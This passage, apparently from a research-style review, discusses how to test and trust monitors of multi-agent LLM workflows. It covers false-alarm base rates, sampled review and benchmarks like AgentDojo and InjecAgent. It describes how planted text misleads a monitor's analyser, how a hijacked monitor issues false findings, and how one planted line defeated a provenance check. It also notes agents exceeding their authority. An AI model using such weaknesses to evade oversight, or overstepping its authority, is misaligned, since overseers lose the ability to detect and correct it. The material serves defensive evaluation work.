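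The last layer is a rule that the analyser's report never counts as independent confirmation of what the analyser read. Suppose Agent A writes that the analyst approved the change by telephone, and the analyser reports that an approval took place. A check that requires two sources might accept the message and the report as two, although both depend on one sentence by Agent A. The RAC system described earlier avoids a similar error because it does not treat a model's explanation as a source of authority.

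Running the same model again adds little. When Canale repeated one triage run with the same settings, the model gave the same verdict on all 169 alerts. A different model might give a different verdict, but that verdict would still be based on the same sentence. The monitor needs evidence that doesn't depend on Agent A, such as the analyst's own confirmation or a record from the telephone system. Without such evidence, the telephone approval remains unconfirmed.

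### Who checks the monitor

Even with all these layers, an attacker could take over the monitor and use it to issue well-formed but false findings, the risk already noted for audit agents. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* calls this the problem of "who assesses the assessor" and leaves open whether collecting evidence about the monitor solves the problem or only moves it up a level. The answer depends on the safeguard and on whether the attacker controls the monitor or has only misled its analyser.

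Separate signing keys prevent Agent B from issuing a finding in the monitor's name. They don't help when the monitor itself produces a false finding, because it signs true and false findings with the same key.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends checking configuration logs for unauthorised changes to the monitor's evaluation rules. It also suggests comparing the events a source sent with those that arrived, which can reveal lost or altered records. Neither check reveals that a document has misled the analyser, because the document is an ordinary input and changes no setting.

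Good records still help investigators after an attack. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* proposes linking each audit finding to digests of its inputs and output, the policy version, and the model and prompt in use. An investigator could then repeat the analysis with and without the suspicious passage, if the company has kept the original text and can still run that version of the model.

Independent sources offer better protection if they don't pass through the monitor. For instance, a second team could run a small program that compares the cloud provider's list of changes with the approval service's list of approvals. If a change had no approval, the program would raise an alarm even if the main monitor had reported nothing. The program doesn't use a language model, so text in a document couldn't mislead it. But it checks only one rule, so the company would need a similar program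 for every rule it wanted to protect this way.

People can check the questions that depend on meaning. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) used a language model to judge whether attacks had succeeded. Because the injected text might also have influenced the judge, the study included a manual review of 100 randomly chosen outputs. Agreement with the judge was high, with a kappa of 0.92, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

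A sample of that size shows whether a judge is generally reliable, but it can easily miss rare failures. Suppose a company has 10,000 runs a month, and hostile text leads the monitor to clear five that should have produced findings. Reviewers who check 200 runs at random have about a 10% chance of catching any of the five. If all five were among 400 runs with privileged calls, checking 200 of those would raise the chance to about 97%. The company should therefore concentrate its reviews on high-impact runs, while still checking some others so that attackers can't rely on any run going unchecked.

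Sampled review works only if the sample includes runs without findings and the monitor does not choose it. Reviewers also need the original records, since the monitor's summary may repeat the error they are looking for. A false explanation that misled the analyser may also mislead a reviewer, unless the reviewer checks it with whoever supposedly authorised the work.

These safeguards make an attack harder because the attacker has to defeat several components with different weaknesses. But to detect the missing approval, the company still has to trust the approval service, the cloud provider's records, a small amount of ordinary software and the administrators who hold the keys. To decide whether the document contained a hostile instruction, it also has to trust the judgement of a person or model that has read it.

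## Testing a monitor and estimating its false alarms

A company can test a monitor by breaking its own workflow on purpose. Suppose it runs the example workflow 200 times in a copy of its systems and removes the approval from 100 of them. The monitor flags 90 of the 100 broken runs and 5 of the 100 intact ones. Its recall is 90% and its false-positive rate is 5%. Its precision is about 95%, because 90 of its 95 alerts were right.

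*ScopeJudge* (2026), a study of monitors for agents that do security testing, reports precision and recall separately because the two kinds of error have different consequences. A miss lets a violation go ahead, while a false alarm only sends a legitimate call to a person for approval. But with enough false alarms, people may start approving calls without reading them.

If a monitor can answer Unknown, those answers should be counted separately from detections and misses. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested a monitor on 120 violations, of which it reported 107, missed seven and returned Unknown for six. Its recall is 89% if Unknown counts as a miss and 94% if those six cases are left out.

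Brömme would also measure delay, lost observations, overhead, behaviour when sources conflict, and resistance to evasion. If an alarm comes too late, no one can prevent the harm. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied five general rules to recorded attacks on an agent running GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Of 1,931 successful attacks, the rules raised an alarm before the last harmful call in 52%, only at that call in 18%, and not at all in 30%. Collecting the records can add to the delay. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor in use at Uber whose sensor gathers records once an hour.

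### What counts as the right answer

The tester knows that a run lacked an approval because the tester removed it, but has no such way to verify whether an agent meant to evade approval. Brömme would therefore score the monitor against the injected condition, not the agent's intent.

Planted text complicates this, because the agent may ignore it. Kahani and colleagues therefore report separately how often the agent committed the violation that an attack was meant to cause. A monitor's score can change a great deal depending on whether it is measured on all attacked runs or only on successful attacks. In the GPT-4o recordings, the attacker's goal was met in 1,931 of 6,680 attacked runs. The five rules raised an alarm in 70% of those successful attacks, but in only 34% of all attacked runs. The 70% figure is the fairer test of a workflow monitor, since an agent that ignored the text may have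 done nothing wrong, but a detector of hostile text should be scored on all attacked runs.

The answer key also has to come from outside the system under test. If a tester deletes an approval record and then builds the answer key from the same log, the key will wrongly show that nobody approved. Brömme suggests using a signed manifest of each scenario or a separate test program. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's own software kept. Linking the entries by their digests exposed none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28.

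Published tests often fall short of this standard. Li and colleagues labelled VIGIL's test runs from the same records that VIGIL reads, and the labels for RAC's tests came from RAC's own conditions. Using a language model to label runs is also risky, because planted text may mislead it too.

For Brömme's monitor, the manifest needs to record what happened and what the monitor could have known. Four versions of the same run show why:

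| Approval | Approval log | Correct state | Error to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped | Working | Unobserved | No finding |
| Skipped | Down, and the monitor knows it | Unknown | A definite answer |
| Given | Down, and the monitor knows it | Unknown | A definite answer |
| Given | Working, but the tester deletes the record without leaving a gap | Unobserved | A claim that nobody approved |

The monitor has the same evidence in the second and third runs, so a fair test can't require it to tell them apart. In the last run, "Unobserved" is correct by Brömme's definition, but the security team would still consider the alert a false alarm, so a test should report both results.

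### The experiment Brömme proposes

Brömme outlines an experiment but has not run it. It would inject four faults into realistic workflows. The paper only names the faults, but in the running example they might look like this:

| Fault | What the tester does | Finding to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Approval bypass | Switches off the approval step in the gateway | Unobserved mandatory event |
| Unauthorised interaction | Makes Agent A contact a database outside its permitted relations | Unauthorised interaction |
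| Spreading injection | Plants an instruction that can pass through Agent A's message to Agent B | Source-associated deviation, if Agent B deviates and the path is traceable |
| Evidence manipulation | Stops the approval log or deletes records from it | Evidence-path anomaly, if the change leaves a detectable sign |

The test would expose five systems to these faults: a filter that checks one call at a time, an anomaly detector, an ordinary specification monitor, Brömme's monitor without evidence-path monitoring (the part that checks the sources for gaps and bypasses), and the full design. The specification monitor is the most informative comparison because it can check the same rules. It should do about as well as the full design when every record arrives, so any advantage from Brömme's additions should appear when records are missing, late or contradictory.

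The experiment would also remove one part of the design at a time. Brömme doesn't predict the results, but the design implies them:

| Part removed | What should get worse |
|---|---|
| Visibility | The monitor reports missing approvals when the log was down |
| Source properties | It accepts an agent's own report as independent confirmation |
| Governed versioning | It judges runs by the wrong rule after a policy change |
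| Evidence-path monitoring | It says nothing when a source stops or loses records |
| Three-valued matching | It forces an unclear record to count as a match or a mismatch |

If removing a part made no difference, a company could leave it out. The most serious result for Brömme would be that explicit visibility did not reduce unsupported claims, which are definite statements the monitor lacks the evidence to make. Suppose analysts approve 100 changes while the log is down. A monitor that ignores visibility would report 100 missing approvals, while the full design should mark all 100 Unknown.

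That version of the test is too easy because the monitor can detect every outage. The test should also include a realistic proportion of silent losses, which the visibility check can't detect. If most real losses were silent, the check would be correct but of little use.

A monitor could avoid every unsupported claim by always answering Unknown, so the tester also has to count the violations it leaves undecided. If visibility reduced unsupported claims mainly by turning correct findings into Unknown, that would count against the design.

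Testing on matched runs that differ only in the approval would prevent a monitor from scoring well just by recognising which tasks tend to contain attacks. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* uses 36 pairs of attack and harmless templates.

### How many alerts would be right

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. The classic statement of this problem is Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), which considers a small computer network that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave ten records each, so only 20 records in a million belong to an intrusion. If a detector catches all 20 and wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the rest, about a third of its alarms are false. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, about 98% are false.

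The same calculation works for agent runs:

precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

Here p is the share of runs that break a rule, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate. The table applies VIGIL's recall of 95.8% and false-positive rate of 10% to 10,000 runs.

| Runs that break a rule | Violations caught | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% (VIGIL's test set) | 4,540 | 526 | 89.6% |
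| 5% | 479 | 950 | 34% |
| 1% | 96 | 990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 999 | 1% |

VIGIL's published precision of 89.6% depends on the high share of violations in its test set. The monitor is equally good in every row, but a larger share of its alerts comes from harmless runs as violations become rarer.

At one violation in 1,000 runs, catching every violation would raise precision only from 0.95% to 0.99%. For half the alerts to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, a hundredth of its measured value. The earlier calculation for missing approvals is a special case in which the false-positive rate is the share of real approvals missing from the log.

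*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a precision of 0.97 to 0.99 for its detector, but on a test set in which 87% of runs had failed. The paper concludes that most flags would be false alarms at realistic failure rates.

With VIGIL's error rates, 4% of alerts would be correct if violations occurred at the 0.4% rate that Xu and colleagues found for agents working alone, and 56% would be correct at the 11.7% rate they found for agents under a supervising agent. Attacks are probably much rarer than broken rules, so a monitor that reports deviations, as Brömme's does, should produce a smaller share of false alarms than one that reports intrusions. The security team still has to work out which deviations are attacks and which are mistakes.

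VIGIL's study of published skills fits this pattern. 77% of its alerts were correct, but at least 16% of the runs had broken a rule.

### Why test rates may not carry over

VIGIL's 10% false-alarm rate comes from eight false alarms in 80 harmless runs, so a standard 95% confidence interval is about 5% to 19%. If 5% of runs broke a rule, that interval would mean that between 21% and 49% of alerts were correct. The rate also depends on the kind of task. Li and colleagues' figures for their two other test sets imply false-positive rates of about 11% on AgentDojo and 1% on household-robot tasks. Zavrak's learned classifiers also raised far more false alarms on one dataset than on the other.

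Having no false alarms on a small test is also weak evidence that a monitor's false-alarm rate is low. On the benchmark built at Uber, ADR detected 67% of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks. That result is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 1.1%. At that rate, if one session in 1,000 contained an attack, about 94% of alerts would be false. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take roughly 3,000 harmless runs without a false alarm.

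ADR also provides rare field data from Uber, which had used it for over ten months and was processing more than 10,000 agent sessions a day with it. Analysts judged 34% of its alerts to be true, 17% to be true but not malicious, and 49% to be false. These results are much better than the worst rows of the table, but well short of the benchmark's zero false alarms.

A company must also choose whether to count false alarms per call or per run. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a data-leak detector with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% per call. If each flag only sends one call to a reviewer, that rate describes the reviewer's workload. If a flag stops the agent, the company needs the rate per run. In the test, 59% of runs contained at least one flag. Independent errors would have produced 69%, but the flags clustered in the same runs.

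People's tolerance for false alarms sets another limit. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff and relied on studies of power station and factory operators. These suggested that most operators would lose faith in an alarm system well before half its alarms were false. Attackers can exploit this, and Axelsson repeats old advice that burglars should try an alarmed building during working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms.

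### What AgentDojo and InjecAgent leave out

Brömme names AgentDojo and InjecAgent as starting points for the prompt-injection part of the experiment. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines 97 user tasks in simulated office, messaging, travel and banking applications with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) now counts over 900. For example, an agent might have to pay a bill while a planted instruction tells it to send money elsewhere. Ordinary code then inspects the applications to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

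*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler test, with 1,054 cases that pair each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions. The test assumes the agent has already fetched the outside content, gives it a response containing the attack, and checks what it does next. The test covers at most two harmful steps, such as reading private data and then emailing it to the attacker.

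Both benchmarks measure whether an agent resists an attack. They can supply recorded attacks for testing a monitor, but the recordings lack much of what a workflow monitor checks. Kekatos and colleagues found this when they replayed AgentDojo runs through rules requiring approval before risky actions. The recordings contain no approvals, so the rules flagged every risky action, and a list of risky words would have performed equally well. In the banking tasks, the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of harmless runs. The recordings also have no timestamps, so they can't be used to test deadlines.

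The replay also tested an attack on the evidence that some rules use to check where a value, such as a payee, came from. One planted line defeated a simple version of this check in 94% to 99% of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Tying the value to the particular lookup that produced it fixed this weakness without raising more false alarms. Kekatos and colleagues propose a twelve-field record format so that future benchmarks can test rules that depend on earlier steps.

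Newer work covers some of the gaps. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tests whether agents stay within the authority their task gives them. In one case, an agent finds the right fix for a bug but publishes sensitive code in a forum while doing so. This too tests agents rather than monitors, but the benchmark by Cao and colleagues has an answer key that lists each unauthorised call, its inputs and the kind of limit it breaks. A tester could compare a monitor's findings with that list call by call.

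Tests with missing or damaged records are rarer. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* injects faults into controlled runs but leaves live workloads to later work. The approval benchmark with matched pairs does not show how well its monitor works when records are missing. *Hearsay* (2026) cites DEMM-Bench, which, judging by its title, tests whether the evidence from running agents is sufficient for governance. A company that wanted to compare all four of Brömme's faults in its own workflow would probably still have to build the test itself, including the approval service and a way to make its log fail.
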